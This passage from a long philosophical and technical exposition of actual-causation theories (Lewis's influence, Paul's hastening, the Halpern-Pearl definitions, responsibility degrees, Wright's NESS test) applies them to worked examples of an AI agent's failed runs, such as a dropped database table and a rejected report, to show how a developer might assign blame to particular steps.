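Lewis later called quasi-dependence a bad idea, and the longer version of *Causation As Influence* gives five reasons. One is trumping. Suppose that, under the laws of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts the first spell, to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell later. Merlin's spell is the cause of the transformation. But Morgana's spell and the transformation match a case in which hers was the only spell, so quasi-dependence counts hers as a cause too. By the same reasoning, a configuration setting that another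 file overrides could count as a cause of the program's behavior.

Double prevention is more common. In Ned Hall's example, an escort pilot shoots down an interceptor that would otherwise have shot down a bomber. The bombing depends on the pilot's action, but it would not have if the interceptor had been about to receive an order to turn back. Switching off the backups before dropping a table works the same way, because it prevents a copy that would have prevented the loss. If the backup disk had been full, the loss would not have depended on switching off the backups, even though the agent did the same thing. Whether that action was a cause therefore depends on the circumstances, and there may be no continuous process from it to the loss for a comparison run to duplicate. Hall responded to such cases by distinguishing two kinds of causation, dependence and production.

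Neither objection changes the verdicts on the deletion and report cases, where no rule gives one error precedence and each effective error works through a direct process. Williamson (2020) defends the 1986 account more generally in *Fragility Influence and Intrinsicality*, arguing that a correct theory has to respect the intrinsic character of causal processes.

### Fragile events and time-stamped outcomes

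Another repair changes the description of the effect. Without Suzy's rock, the bottle would have shattered a little later, and that might count as a different shattering. Lewis calls an event fragile if a slight difference in its time or manner would have made it a different event. If the disappearance of the table is fragile, the deletion at step 7 is a different event from the deletion that the job would have carried out at step 10. The deletion that actually occurred depended on step 7 but not on step 3.

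Time-stamped variables, like those Hitchcock uses for the poisoned coffee, express this without any view about when two events are the same:

- M8 = 1 if the table is missing after step 8, so M8 = D7
- M12 = 1 if the table is missing at step 12, so M12 = D7 or D10

| Actions removed | Missing after step 8 | Missing at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Step 3 | yes | yes |
| Step 7 | no | yes |
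| Steps 3 and 7 | no | no |

Step 7 is a but-for cause of the table being missing after step 8, but not of it being missing at the end. Step 3 is not a but-for cause of either.

The time stamp has to fall between the end of step 7, when the table was actually deleted, and step 10, when the job would have deleted it, so whoever chooses the stamp must already know when the job was due. This repair works for the table's disappearance but not for the checker's verdict. If the job had deleted the table, the checker would still have run at step 12 and returned the same result, so even a very fragile version of the verdict does not depend on step 7. The earlier deletion time matters to people who use the database between steps 7 and 10, but it makes no difference to a benchmark that inspects only the final state.

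Lewis objects that people do not normally treat events as so fragile that a slight delay would make them different events. Hanging the outlaw Ned Kelly caused his death even though he would have died someday anyway, and it seems right that without the hanging he would have died a different death. But if a bottle had shattered a fraction of a second later, that would seem to be the same shattering. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it because he wanted that very event to take place. He concludes that no definite amount of delay turns one event into another.

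His other objection concerns spurious causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the exact time of the victim's death depends on dinner as well as on the poison. Agent runs contain many similar cases. Suppose that step 6 of the deletion case was a harmless pause, and that without it the agent would have dropped the table at step 6. The table then disappeared at step 7 rather than step 6 only because the agent paused. If the failure is defined as the table's disappearance at exactly step 7, the pause is a but-for cause of it, just as the drop command is. The coarser outcome "missing after step 8" avoids this result, because the table would have been missing by then with or without the pause.

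### Hastening and delaying

The pause delayed the deletion, and people generally do not think that delaying an event causes it. In an example from Bennett's *Event-causation* (1987), heavy rain in April prevents a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June instead. The June fire would not have occurred without the rain, yet Bennett finds it unacceptable to say that the rain caused a forest fire. Hastening an event, however, does count as causing it. If lightning burns a forest that would have burned later anyway, the lightning still causes the fire.

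Bennett allows that an act that delays an event can sometimes also help to cause it. For example, someone disrupts a wedding and in doing so affects a witness, who months later brings the couple back together. The disruption both delayed the marriage and helped to cause it. Bennett also considers the defence that delaying an event always counts as causing it, and that saying so is merely misleading. This defence needs an explanation of why the statement misleads. The only good explanation he can find is that people hasten events far more often than they delay them, which he calls plainly false.

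He then argues that the contrast makes the simple counterfactual analysis contradictory. In his example, a kick sends a pebble off a wall just before a wrecking ball would have knocked it down. The argument also works for the table. In one run, the agent drops the table at step 7. In another, an interruption stops the command, and the job deletes the table at step 10. Suppose that the second run is what would have happened if the command had been absent from the first, and that the first is what would have happened if the interruption had been absent from the second.

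- The command hastened the deletion and so caused it. By the counterfactual analysis, the deletion at step 7 would not have occurred without the command, so the deletion at step 10 is a different event.
- The interruption delayed the deletion and so did not cause it. By the same analysis, the deletion at step 10 would still have occurred without the interruption, so the deletion at step 7 is the same event.

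The two conclusions cannot both be true. Bennett considers ways to let one deletion stand in for the other but not the reverse, and rejects them as devices for saving the theory.

A correction that L. A. Paul proposed in 1998 avoids the contradiction. Under her definition, E depends on C if, without C, E would not have occurred or would have occurred later than it did. We therefore don't have to decide whether the later event would have been the same one. The definition gives good results in the deletion case. Step 7 is a cause, because without it the table would have disappeared three steps later, while step 3 and the pause are not causes. In the report case, neither error is a cause. However, the definition still counts harmless actions as causes if they hasten a failure. For example, if the agent saved a step by not listing a directory, that omission would be a cause of the deletion because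 it made the deletion happen earlier.

Lewis adopts Paul's approach but drops the preference for hastening, and reports that Paul agrees. For him it is enough that, without C, E would have occurred at a different time or in a different manner, so the pause is a cause after all. He thinks people are reluctant to call a delay a cause because it often prevents an earlier version of an event and thereby causes a later one. Asked whether the delay prevented the event or caused it, people overlook the possibility that it did both. Lewis also points out that Bennett had rejected the asymmetry between hastening and delaying by 1988. Lewis's explanation fits the pause well enough, since the pause did prevent a deletion at step 6. But a developer who accepted it would still want some way to rank the drop command above the pause.

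### Influence

Lewis's 2000 account allows for such rankings. An alteration of an event is a very specific version of it, with its exact time and manner, or a similar event that one might regard as different. C influences E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. The longer version of *Causation As Influence* compares this to wiggling each part of an unfamiliar machine and watching what else moves.

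The table below applies the idea to the timing of the deletion. Each entry gives the step at which the deleted table would have disappeared if only the item in the column heading had been different and the command had followed directly after the pause.

| Change in timing | Drop command | Length of pause | Scheduled job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step earlier or shorter | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
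| One step later or longer | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Two steps later or longer | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Small changes to the command at step 7 change when the table is deleted, while small changes to the job scheduled at step 3 have no effect. Step 7 therefore has more influence on the deletion than step 3. But step 3 also has influence if larger changes count, because the job would have deleted the table first if the agent had scheduled it for step 6 instead of step 10. The comparison depends heavily on Lewis's requirement that alterations be "not-too-distant", and he gives no measure of distance.

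Influence also handles trumping, which quasi-dependence could not handle. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. For the same reason, the configuration file that takes precedence has influence and the one it overrides does not.

The pause, however, has the same effect on timing as the command. And if tiny differences count, so does almost everything else. Lewis admits that the gravity of a distant planet slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. An agent's run is probably at least as sensitive, because earlier text can affect the wording of any later command, which may change exactly how the failure happens.

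Lewis replies that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we may call a box empty when it contains a little dust. He sees that this is not quite enough, because a preempting cause can also make only a small difference. If the job had been due at step 8, removing the drop command would have delayed the deletion by one step, and removing the pause would have advanced it by one step. He adds that influence comes in degrees. Suzy's throw can make much more difference than Billy's even when both differences are small, and people describe a large difference in degree as if it were all or nothing. If Billy's throw made as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis would call it a joint cause.

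Lewis's appeal to degrees of influence helps with the pause, because changing the drop command so that it emptied the table or dropped a different one would have changed the loss in ways that no change to the pause could. But the pause still has some influence, and Lewis gives no threshold below which an influence stops being a cause. Williamson finds influence too imprecise to serve as an analysis of causation and argues that the two are distinct phenomena. The pause supports that criticism because it influenced when the table disappeared, yet the agent would still have failed without it.

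Lewis still needs chains, because each event in a series can influence the next without the first influencing the last. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and will take control if he is about to stray from the behaviour she wants. He does not stray, so she does nothing. No change to his initial brain state would have made him act differently, yet that state influenced a later one, which influenced his behaviour. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, uses similar cases to argue against the theory and notes that it covers only deterministic worlds.

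The restriction isn't a problem in the two worked cases, where both actions are fixed, but agents often choose their actions partly at random. Lewis expected the same solutions to work when chance is involved, though he had no complete account of how. In his example, terrorists place unreliable bombs on two flights and only one explodes. The other bomb also raises the probability of the headline "Airline bomb disaster" but doesn't cause it.

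### The report case has only one time of failure

None of these ways of using time distinguishes between the two mistakes in the report case. Both reached the checker in the same file at the same moment. Correcting only the currency or only the dates would not have changed the time of the rejection. There was no interval in which only one of the mistakes had caused the rejection.

Neither error affects the manner of the rejection more than the other. If the checker returns only a 0 or a 1, altering one error while keeping the other changes nothing, so neither has any influence. If it also lists the mismatches it found, altering the currency changes one entry and altering the dates changes another, so both errors influence the rejection in much the same way.

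Putting the time stamp on the draft would create an asymmetry between the two errors, but it would not show that the currency error preempted the wrong dates. After step 8 the draft already contains the wrong currency, so step 4 is a but-for cause of its being unacceptable at that point and step 9 is not. Applied mechanically, the method that picked out the drop command would now pick out the currency error. But an unacceptable draft is not yet a rejected report, and the agent could still have corrected it. The currency error also did not stop the wrong dates from reaching the checker, whereas the drop command left the scheduled job with nothing to delete.

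## Halpern and Pearl's structural-equation definitions

In the deletion case, Lewis's chain from the drop command to the failure breaks at its last link, because the scheduled job would have deleted the table if the command had not. The link would hold if the job still did nothing, as in the actual run. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl base their definition of causation on tests of this kind. They count an action as a cause if the outcome depends on it under a suitable contingency, in which certain other variables are held at stated values.

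Halpern and Pearl explain the idea in *Causes and Explanations* (2000; journal version 2005) with two fires, A and B, where A destroys a house before B can. The loss depends on fire A under the contingency that nobody lit fire B, but it also depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody lit fire A, even though fire B burned nothing. A definition therefore has to rule out some contingencies. Halpern and Pearl want to allow only those that "do not interfere with active causal processes", and they have twice changed how they turn that phrase into checkable conditions.

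### Hitchcock's active routes

Christopher Hitchcock proposed a simpler rule in 2001, which Halpern (2015) compares with his own in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Under Hitchcock's rule, a path from an action to the outcome is active if changing the action changes the outcome while every variable off the path is held at its actual value. An action is a cause if it has an active path to the outcome. In the deletion case, the path from B7 through D7 to F is active because, with A3 held at 1 and D10 at 0, removing the command makes D7 and then F equal to 0. The path from A3 through D10 to F is not active because, with D7 held at 1, the table is gone whatever the agent does at step 3.

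Under the rule, neither error is a cause in the report case, because testing the path from one error leaves the other in place. Hitchcock's second version relaxes the rule by allowing variables off the path to take some values other than their actual ones.

Looking at one path at a time can also miss an ordinary but-for cause. Suppose an agent misreads a customer's name at step 2 and copies it into an invoice and a letter, and the error in either document is enough to fail the final check. The run would have passed if the agent had read the name correctly. But testing the path through one document leaves the name wrong in the other, so the run still fails and the test misses the misreading as a cause. Halpern gives an abstract example with this structure and sees no obvious way to repair the rule while holding variables only at their actual values.

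### The 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions

All three of the Halpern-Pearl definitions apply to a model together with the values its variables took in the actual case. Let X be the candidate cause, which may be one variable or several. X is a cause of the failure if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X had the stated value and the failure occurred.
- AC2: the failure depends on X under a permitted contingency.
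- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a table and listing a directory would together count as a cause of the table's loss. The versions of the definition differ only in AC2.

For the 2001 version, one divides the model's variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables that carry its influence to the failure, and W contains the rest. AC2 then requires some alternative value for X and some setting of W, the contingency, with these results:

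- (a) If X takes the alternative value and W the contingency, the failure does not occur.
- (b) If X keeps its actual value and W takes the contingency, the failure occurs, and it still occurs if one puts any selection of the variables in Z back to their actual values.

Clause (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. Clause (b) guards against contingencies that activate a process idle in the actual run.

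Mark Hopkins and Pearl found that clause (b) was too weak. In their example, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots the prisoner dead. Similarly, an agent might write a script at step 2 that would delete a table, never run it, and drop the table directly at step 5. The table is lost if the agent both writes and runs the script, or if it issues the drop command. Under the 2001 version, writing the script is a cause of the loss, because the loss depends on whether the script exists under the contingency that the agent runs the script and does not issue the command.

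The 2005 version blocks this by strengthening clause (b). The failure must also occur when only some of the variables in W take their contingency values and the others follow their usual equations. If the agent does not issue the command and the variable for running the script keeps its actual value of 0, the table survives even though the script exists, so writing the script does not satisfy the new clause.

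Jonathan Livengood gave a further counterexample, an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2. Under both early versions, the two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if a third candidate is added to the ballot, even one who gets no votes. The same problem would arise for an agent that drafts 19 answers and submits the most common one. Suppose 17 drafts contain the same wrong answer and two are correct. If the drafts could also have contained some third answer, the two correct drafts would be causes of the wrong submission. In the contingency where eight of the wrong drafts give the third answer instead, switching one correct draft to that answer produces a tie.

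Halpern's 2015 version permits only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. This reduces AC2 to one clause, which requires that changing X prevent the failure under some such contingency. Clause (b) becomes unnecessary, because leaving X alone under such a contingency reproduces the actual run. The correct drafts are no longer causes or parts of causes.

| Version | Permitted values for the other variables | Further check with X at its actual value |
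|---|---|---|
| 2001 | any | failure under the whole contingency, whichever variables in Z one puts back |
| 2005 | any | the same, for the whole contingency and every part of it |
| 2015 | actual values only | none needed |

The 2015 version is also easier to compute. Under it, checking whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed contingency is quick to verify but may take long to find. Under the 2001 version, the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because verifying a contingency requires a second search through the selections in clause (b). The difference doesn't matter for a model with five variables but could for a run of several hundred steps.

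The three versions agree on simple cases. Every but-for cause is a cause under all of them, so they differ from the but-for test only by adding causes.

### The deletion case, line by line

Under the 2015 version, step 7 meets the conditions as follows:

- AC1: B7 and F are both 1 in the actual run.
- AC2: hold D10 at its actual value of 0 and set B7 to 0. D7 becomes 0, so F = D7 or D10 gives 0, and the failure vanishes.
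- AC3: B7 is a single variable, so there is nothing to remove.

Step 7 is therefore a cause. To test step 3, we set A3 to 0. We can then hold any subset of B7, D7 and D10 at their actual values of 1, 1 and 0. D7 stays at 1 under all eight subsets, so the run fails every time.

Step 3 is not part of any larger cause either. Preventing the failure requires D7 to be 0, so a larger cause would have to include B7 or D7. Each of these is a cause by itself when D10 stays at 0, so a set that adds A3 to either one violates AC3.

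The two earlier versions reach the same verdicts in a different way. They can test step 7 under the contingency that the agent never scheduled the job, and the natural contingency for testing step 3 is that the agent never issued the drop command.

| Test | A3 | B7 | D7 | D10 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7, clause (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 7, clause (b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 3, clause (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
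| Step 3, clause (b), nothing put back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3, clause (b), D10 put back to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row rules out step 3 as a cause. Without the drop command, the job deletes the table, which it did not do in the actual run. If we set D10 back to its actual value, scheduling the job no longer produces a failure. No row rules out step 7, because the command deletes the table whether or not a job exists.

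No other contingency makes step 3 a cause of the failure. Clause (a) requires D7 to be 0. If the contingency also fixes D10, step 3 cannot affect the failure, because it acts only through D10. If the contingency leaves D10 free, clause (b) allows D10 to be reset to 0, and the table then survives.

These verdicts concern the checker's result at step 12, which the time-based accounts could not explain. Halpern and Pearl illustrate the problem with Joe, who cannot drink a cocktail from the shattered bottle on Tuesday night. Suzy's throw is a cause of his disappointment, although without it he would have missed the same drink at the same moment. They present this as an objection to Paul's definition in terms of hastening.

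The definitions also give a more sensible result for the agent that took administrator rights to drop a table it had protected. Under Lewis's chains, protecting the table counted as a cause of losing it. It is not a cause under any version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, because no contingency makes an unprotected table safer from the drop command than a protected one. Protecting the table caused the agent to take the rights, and taking the rights caused the loss, but causation need not be transitive under these definitions.

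### The report case, line by line

In the report case, F = C4 or E9, and both errors are present. The 2001 and 2005 versions let us consider the contingency in which the dates are right. The report then passes if the currency is right and fails if it is wrong. With the wrong currency, the report also fails when the dates are set back to their wrong values, so step 4 is a cause. The same reasoning with the two errors swapped shows that step 9 is also a cause.

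The 2015 version lets one hold E9 only at 1, and the report then fails whatever its currency. Neither error is a cause by itself. The pair is a cause, because correcting both errors prevents the failure and correcting only one does not, so each error is part of a cause. Halpern treats being part of a cause as the counterpart of being a cause under the earlier versions, and he proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two.

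All three versions treat two symmetric errors alike, as Lewis required. The 2015 version also distinguishes redundant errors from errors that were both needed for the outcome. If an agent switches off the backups and drops a table, and the loss required both actions, each action is a cause by itself. Under the earlier versions, both kinds of run have two causes.

Under the 2015 version, the cause in the report case is {4, 9}, which is also the minimal repair set. In the deletion case, the cause is step 7 alone, but the minimal repair set is {3, 7}, so the run would still fail if a developer corrected only step 7.

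A checker that counts mistakes shows why clause (b) concerns only the outcome, not the steps leading to it. Suppose the checker counts two mismatches and rejects any report with at least one. In 2007, Ned Hall considered a stricter definition, under which a contingency may not change any variable on the path from cause to effect. It would give the right verdicts on the deletion case, but neither error in the report would be a cause, because every useful contingency changes the count. Correcting the dates, for example, lowers it to one. Halpern makes this objection using the example of a machine that tallies votes. Under his own definition, adding the counter does not change the status of the two errors.

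### Degrees of responsibility

Two errors can both be causes without being equally decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference by how far one must depart from the actual case before the outcome depends on the action:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An action that is a cause has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that a permitted contingency changes from their actual values. An action that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others must change their votes before that voter's choice decides the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1.

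Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 version of causation. Applying their measure to the two cases gives:

| Action | Contingency with fewest changes | k | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7, deletion case | D10 stays at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 3, deletion case | none | – | 0 |
| Step 4, report case | E9 changes to 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Step 9, report case | C4 changes to 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Step 7 has responsibility 1 only if we accept a contingency that keeps D10 at 0 while removing the command. In that contingency, a scheduled job comes due and the table is there, but the job fails to delete it. Chockler and Halpern discuss the corresponding contingency for Suzy, in which Billy's accurate throw misses an intact bottle. They allow a modeller to reject this contingency as unreasonable, which lowers Suzy's responsibility from 1 to 1/2. Their introduction gives her 1/2 without mentioning the alternative.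 If the modeller likewise assumes that the job would have worked, step 7 also has responsibility 1/2, because the smallest change is then to remove the job. Step 3 has responsibility 0 either way, so the ranking does not change.

A developer can also average responsibility over uncertain facts. Suppose the log omits the time of the scheduled job, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the command deleted the table first and a 20% chance that the job did. The expected responsibility is 0.8 for step 7 and 0.2 for step 3. Chockler and Halpern call this average "blame" when its probabilities are the ones the agent held, or should have held, before acting. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten is loaded and no marksman knows which, the marksman with the loaded rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

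### When the process variables are missing

The main objection to the Halpern-Pearl approach is that its verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller omits D7 and D10, the deletion case becomes F = A3 or B7, although the run and the definitions are the same. Steps 3 and 7 are then both causes under the 2005 version and a joint cause under the 2015 version, with responsibility 1/2 each.

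Adding only D10 is enough to make step 7 the sole cause among the two actions. The equation for F becomes F = B7 or D10, with D10 = A3 and not B7. Adding only D7 gives F = A3 or D7, which leaves the two actions symmetric.

Halpern and Pearl anticipate the complaint that such variables put the answer into the model in advance. They concede that giving the bottle three states, namely intact, shattered by Suzy's rock and shattered by Billy's, "borders on cheating". They also acknowledge a flaw in the better model. Suzy's hit blocks Billy's directly in the equations, whereas in the story the broken bottle does so. Their answer is a model with a separate variable for the state of the bottle at each moment. For the deletion case, with M7 and M10 for the table's being missing after steps 7 and 10, it would be:

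- M7 = B7
- D10 = A3 and not M7
- M10 = M7 or D10
- F = M10

These equations encode only that a command deletes a table, that a job can delete only a table that exists, and that a deleted table stays deleted. None of them specifies which action was responsible for the loss. The same derivations as before show that step 7 is a cause and step 3 is not. This is a good reply to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't answer the objection that someone has to choose the variables.

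Halpern and Hitchcock argue that, although the choice of model is partly subjective, a model is still open to criticism if it misleads people about the effects of interventions or cannot represent interventions that matter. The three-variable model of the deletion case predicts the result correctly for every combination of steps 3 and 7, but it cannot represent an intervention on the scheduler. If a developer replays the run without the drop command and with the scheduler switched off, the table will stay intact, and only a model with D10 can represent that experiment.

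They also suggest checking whether the verdict on an action settles as one adds variables to the model. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. If it keeps switching, an opponent has good reason to distrust any particular model in the series. In the deletion case, adding D10 changes the verdict, but adding M7 and M10 does not. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no further variable would reverse the verdict.

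### Variables that create a false preemption

An added variable can also make a symmetric case look like preemption. Halpern shows this with the forest fire, and his construction carries over to the report case. Let O9 = 1 if the dates are the report's only error:

- O9 = E9 and not C4
- F = C4 or O9

These equations have the same form as the deletion case with D10 and without D7. Under all three versions, the currency error is now a cause, and the date error is not part of any cause. If we instead defined a variable for "the currency is the only error", the two errors would swap roles. Halpern considers this a feature, because someone who includes just one of these variables has shown an interest in whether that one error was responsible. For a developer comparing two errors, it looks more like a defect, since the result depends on which error the developer asked about first.

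Another of Halpern and Hitchcock's rules helps here by forbidding variables whose values are logically related, since some interventions on them would be meaningless. Showing that the currency error is a cause requires correcting the currency, keeping the wrong dates and holding O9 at 0. This setting is contradictory because the dates would be the report's only error, while O9 = 0 means that they are not. The corresponding setting in the deletion case, a job that fails to run, is unusual but possible.

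The rule allows the same equation if O9 stands for a separate event. In the late-preemption variant of the report case, the checker reads the currency first and stops at the first mismatch. Let O9 = 1 if it reports a date mismatch. That report is a separate event, which a bug in the checker could prevent. So the equations alone do not settle whether a run involved preemption, and the modeller has to be able to identify the event the variable represents.

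The range of values a variable can take can also affect what counts as a cause. Halpern describes two companies that put 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The larger polluter is a but-for cause. Under the earlier versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. The 2015 version does not count the smaller polluter as a cause in either case. The same problem arises when an agent overspends a budget through two purchases, and a log of what it spent does not record what else it might have spent.

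### What a run's log has to contain

If a developer knows only that the agent scheduled a job, issued a command and failed, they have to use the three-variable model. With that model, the Halpern-Pearl definitions give no reason to identify step 7 rather than step 3 as the cause.

One further record is enough, such as the job's message that it found no table. A database report that the drop command succeeded would also be enough, because the job could not then have deleted the table. If neither message survives, the developer can restore the original environment, rerun the recorded actions up to step 7 and look for the table.

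How the log stores this information also affects the model. A single field with the value "command" or "job" cannot represent a run in which neither process deleted anything. Halpern and Hitchcock consider an equivalent variable for the bottle example, with one value for Suzy's rock hitting it and another for Billy's. In that model, no contingency makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw, so the definition fails to identify her throw as the actual cause. Each process that could have caused the failure therefore needs its own variable, and preferably its own line in the log.

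### Normality

Hall raised another difficulty in 2007: two situations can have equations of the same form but require different causal judgments. Hitchcock and Eric Hiddleston gave similar examples. In Hitchcock's, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Most people count the lightning as a cause of the fire, but not the antidote as a cause of the survival. An agent that cleans an already clean input file contributes as little to its success as the bodyguard does to the man's survival.

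Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than the equations and adds a theory of what normally happens. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, each complete assignment of values gets a rank, with 0 for the most normal. Clause (a) may use only situations at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning is less normal than not poisoning, so clause (a) may not use a situation with poison in the coffee to test whether the antidote is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself even without the ranking, but it is part of a cause until the ranking excludes it.

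Harmless delays also require some restriction of this kind. In the earlier example, the agent would have dropped the table at step 6 instead of step 7 if it had not paused. Suppose a model has one variable for whether the command runs at step 6 and another for whether the table is missing after step 6. One can remove the pause, let the command run at step 6, and still hold the table present afterwards, as it was in the actual run. If D10 also stays at 0, the table survives, so the pause counts as a cause of the failure. Halpern and Pearl found the same problem with a noise that makes Suzy throw slightly later. They let the modeller list the allowable settings and leave out those in which a rock hits the bottle without breaking it.

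The same remedy can change the result for step 7. Suppose each harmful action adds 1 to a situation's rank and a scheduler's failure to run a job adds 2, so the actual run has rank 2. Under the 2015 version, step 7 can be shown to be a cause only by removing the command while the scheduled job does nothing. That situation has rank 3, so it is less normal than the actual run and not permitted. Steps 3 and 7 then form a joint cause, as in the report case. If a scheduler failure adds only 1, step 7 is again a cause by itself. The 2005 version avoids this problem because it allows step 7 to be tested in a run with neither harmful action, which has rank 0, and clause (b) still excludes step 3.

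Halpern and Hitchcock recognise that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. They point to evidence that people judge normality by statistical frequency, moral rules, institutional policies and how a device is supposed to function, and they expect these considerations to constrain the ranking without always settling it. Database schedulers are supposed to run their jobs and nearly always do, so statistical frequency and proper function support the same ranking, which makes the problem for the 2015 version a practical one.

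### Agents that act partly at random

Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, so chance is represented by probabilities over the context, the values that come from outside the model. For an agent that samples its next action, the random draw is part of the context. The less consistent agent described earlier drops the table only some of the time, and in the failed run the draw led to the drop command. The test for causes keeps that draw fixed, so step 7 caused the failure and step 3 did not. A fresh rerun makes a new draw, which changes the context as well as the action.

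An action's outcome can also depend on chance. Suppose the drop command at step 7 works with probability 0.95, and the job scheduled at step 3 deletes an existing table with probability 0.9. With both actions, the run fails with probability 0.995. Without step 3 the probability would be 0.95, and without step 7 it would be 0.9. Each action therefore raised the probability of failure, and a theory that equates causing with raising probability would count both as causes.

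Luke Fenton-Glynn's *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition of 'Actual Cause'* (2017) defines a cause, roughly, as an action that raises the probability of the outcome under some contingency, and still raises it when any of the variables in Z are restored to their actual values. If the agent never scheduled the job, the drop command raises the probability of failure from 0 to 0.95, and restoring D7 or D10 does not reduce that. If the agent never issued the command, scheduling the job raises the probability from 0 to 0.9, but once D10 is restored to 0, the probability is 0 with or without the scheduled job. So step 7 is a cause and step 3 is not, as in the deterministic case.

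Sander Beckers's *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) uses equations that may allow several values for a variable even when all its direct causes are fixed. If an equation's inputs are the same in an imagined case as in the actual one, the variable keeps its actual value. Under this rule, an agent whose choice at step 7 did not depend on step 3 would still issue the drop command after a correction at step 3. If the choice did depend on step 3, the agent might or might not drop the table.

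## Accounts that ask which step produced the failure

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, one shows that step 7 caused the loss of the table by imagining that a scheduled job comes due, finds the table and leaves it alone. Some philosophers prefer to look at what happened in the run. The drop command reached the database and the table disappeared. The job started, found no table and stopped. On this view, a cause is whatever brought about the effect through a completed process, even if the effect did not depend on it.

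Ned Hall gave the view its best-known form in 2004, when he argued that "cause" stands for two different relations, dependence and production. The but-for test detects dependence. A cause produces an effect if its influence passes along a chain of intermediate events to the effect. In most cases both relations hold. In the deletion case, step 7 produced the loss, although the loss did not depend on it. Step 3 did not produce the loss, and the loss did not depend on it either. In the report case, both errors reached the checker in the finished file, so both produced the rejection, although it depended on neither.

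There is some experimental evidence that people care about both relations. In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens cite 2015 work by Gerstenberg and colleagues, who tested the idea on physical cases and found that causal judgments combine the two, though with a less formal notion of production. Gerstenberg and colleagues distinguish between affecting whether an effect occurs and affecting how it occurs. In those terms, neither step 3 nor step 7 made a difference to whether the table was lost, and only step 7 made a difference to how it was lost. The evidence for verdicts on particular cases is often thinner. Beckers and Vennekens write that people "unanimously" judge Suzy's throw to be the sole cause of the shattering, but they cite no survey for it.

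### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright had already proposed a test of this kind, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, in a 1985 article on tort law. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

A condition passes the but-for test if the effect would not have occurred without it. To pass the NESS test, it only has to be necessary for the sufficiency of one set of conditions. In the report case, the wrong currency was sufficient for the rejection by itself, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so step 4 passes. Step 9 passes for the same reason. A harmless directory listing fails because any sufficient set that contains it would still be sufficient without it.

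In the deletion case, scheduling the job at step 3 guarantees that the table will be gone by step 12, since the job will delete it unless something else already has. Step 3 therefore belongs to a sufficient set and seems to pass the test. Excluding it requires applying the test to each link of the process instead of to the run as a whole. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a formal version of this, taken from Sander Beckers. The value of one variable directly NESS-causes the value of another if it belongs to a set of actual values that guarantees the second value through the second variable's own equation, and the set would not guarantee it without the first value. An action NESS-causes the failure if a chain of such links connects them.

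| Proposed link | Actual values that guarantee the result | Does the set need the first item? |
|---|---|---|
| B7 = 1 to D7 = 1 | B7 = 1 | yes |
| D7 = 1 to F = 1 | D7 = 1 | yes |
| A3 = 1 to D10 = 1 | none, because D10 was 0 | – |
| A3 = 1 to D10 = 0 | D7 = 1 | no |

The third row excludes step 3. In this model, scheduling a job can help to bring about only a deletion at step 10, and no such deletion occurred. Scheduling the job did not help to bring about the absence of that deletion either, because the earlier drop command was enough to guarantee that absence.

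Critics argue that this makes the test circular. If "sufficient" means only that the conditions guarantee the effect, the test counts step 3 as a cause. If it means that the conditions led to the effect through a completed causal process, the test relies on the notion of causation it was supposed to define.

The formal version answers part of the charge. It takes its equations from general knowledge about databases, such as that a job can delete only a table that exists, and its values from the log. Neither includes the claim that step 7 caused the failure. But the equations are causal claims, and someone has to decide which links to include. With only the equation F = A3 or B7, both steps count as causes, as they do under the Halpern-Pearl definitions of 2001 and 2005. NESS is therefore a poor way to explain causation to someone without causal concepts. That need not matter to a developer,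 who knows how the scheduler works and wants to know what happened in one run.

### Actions that only reroute a failure

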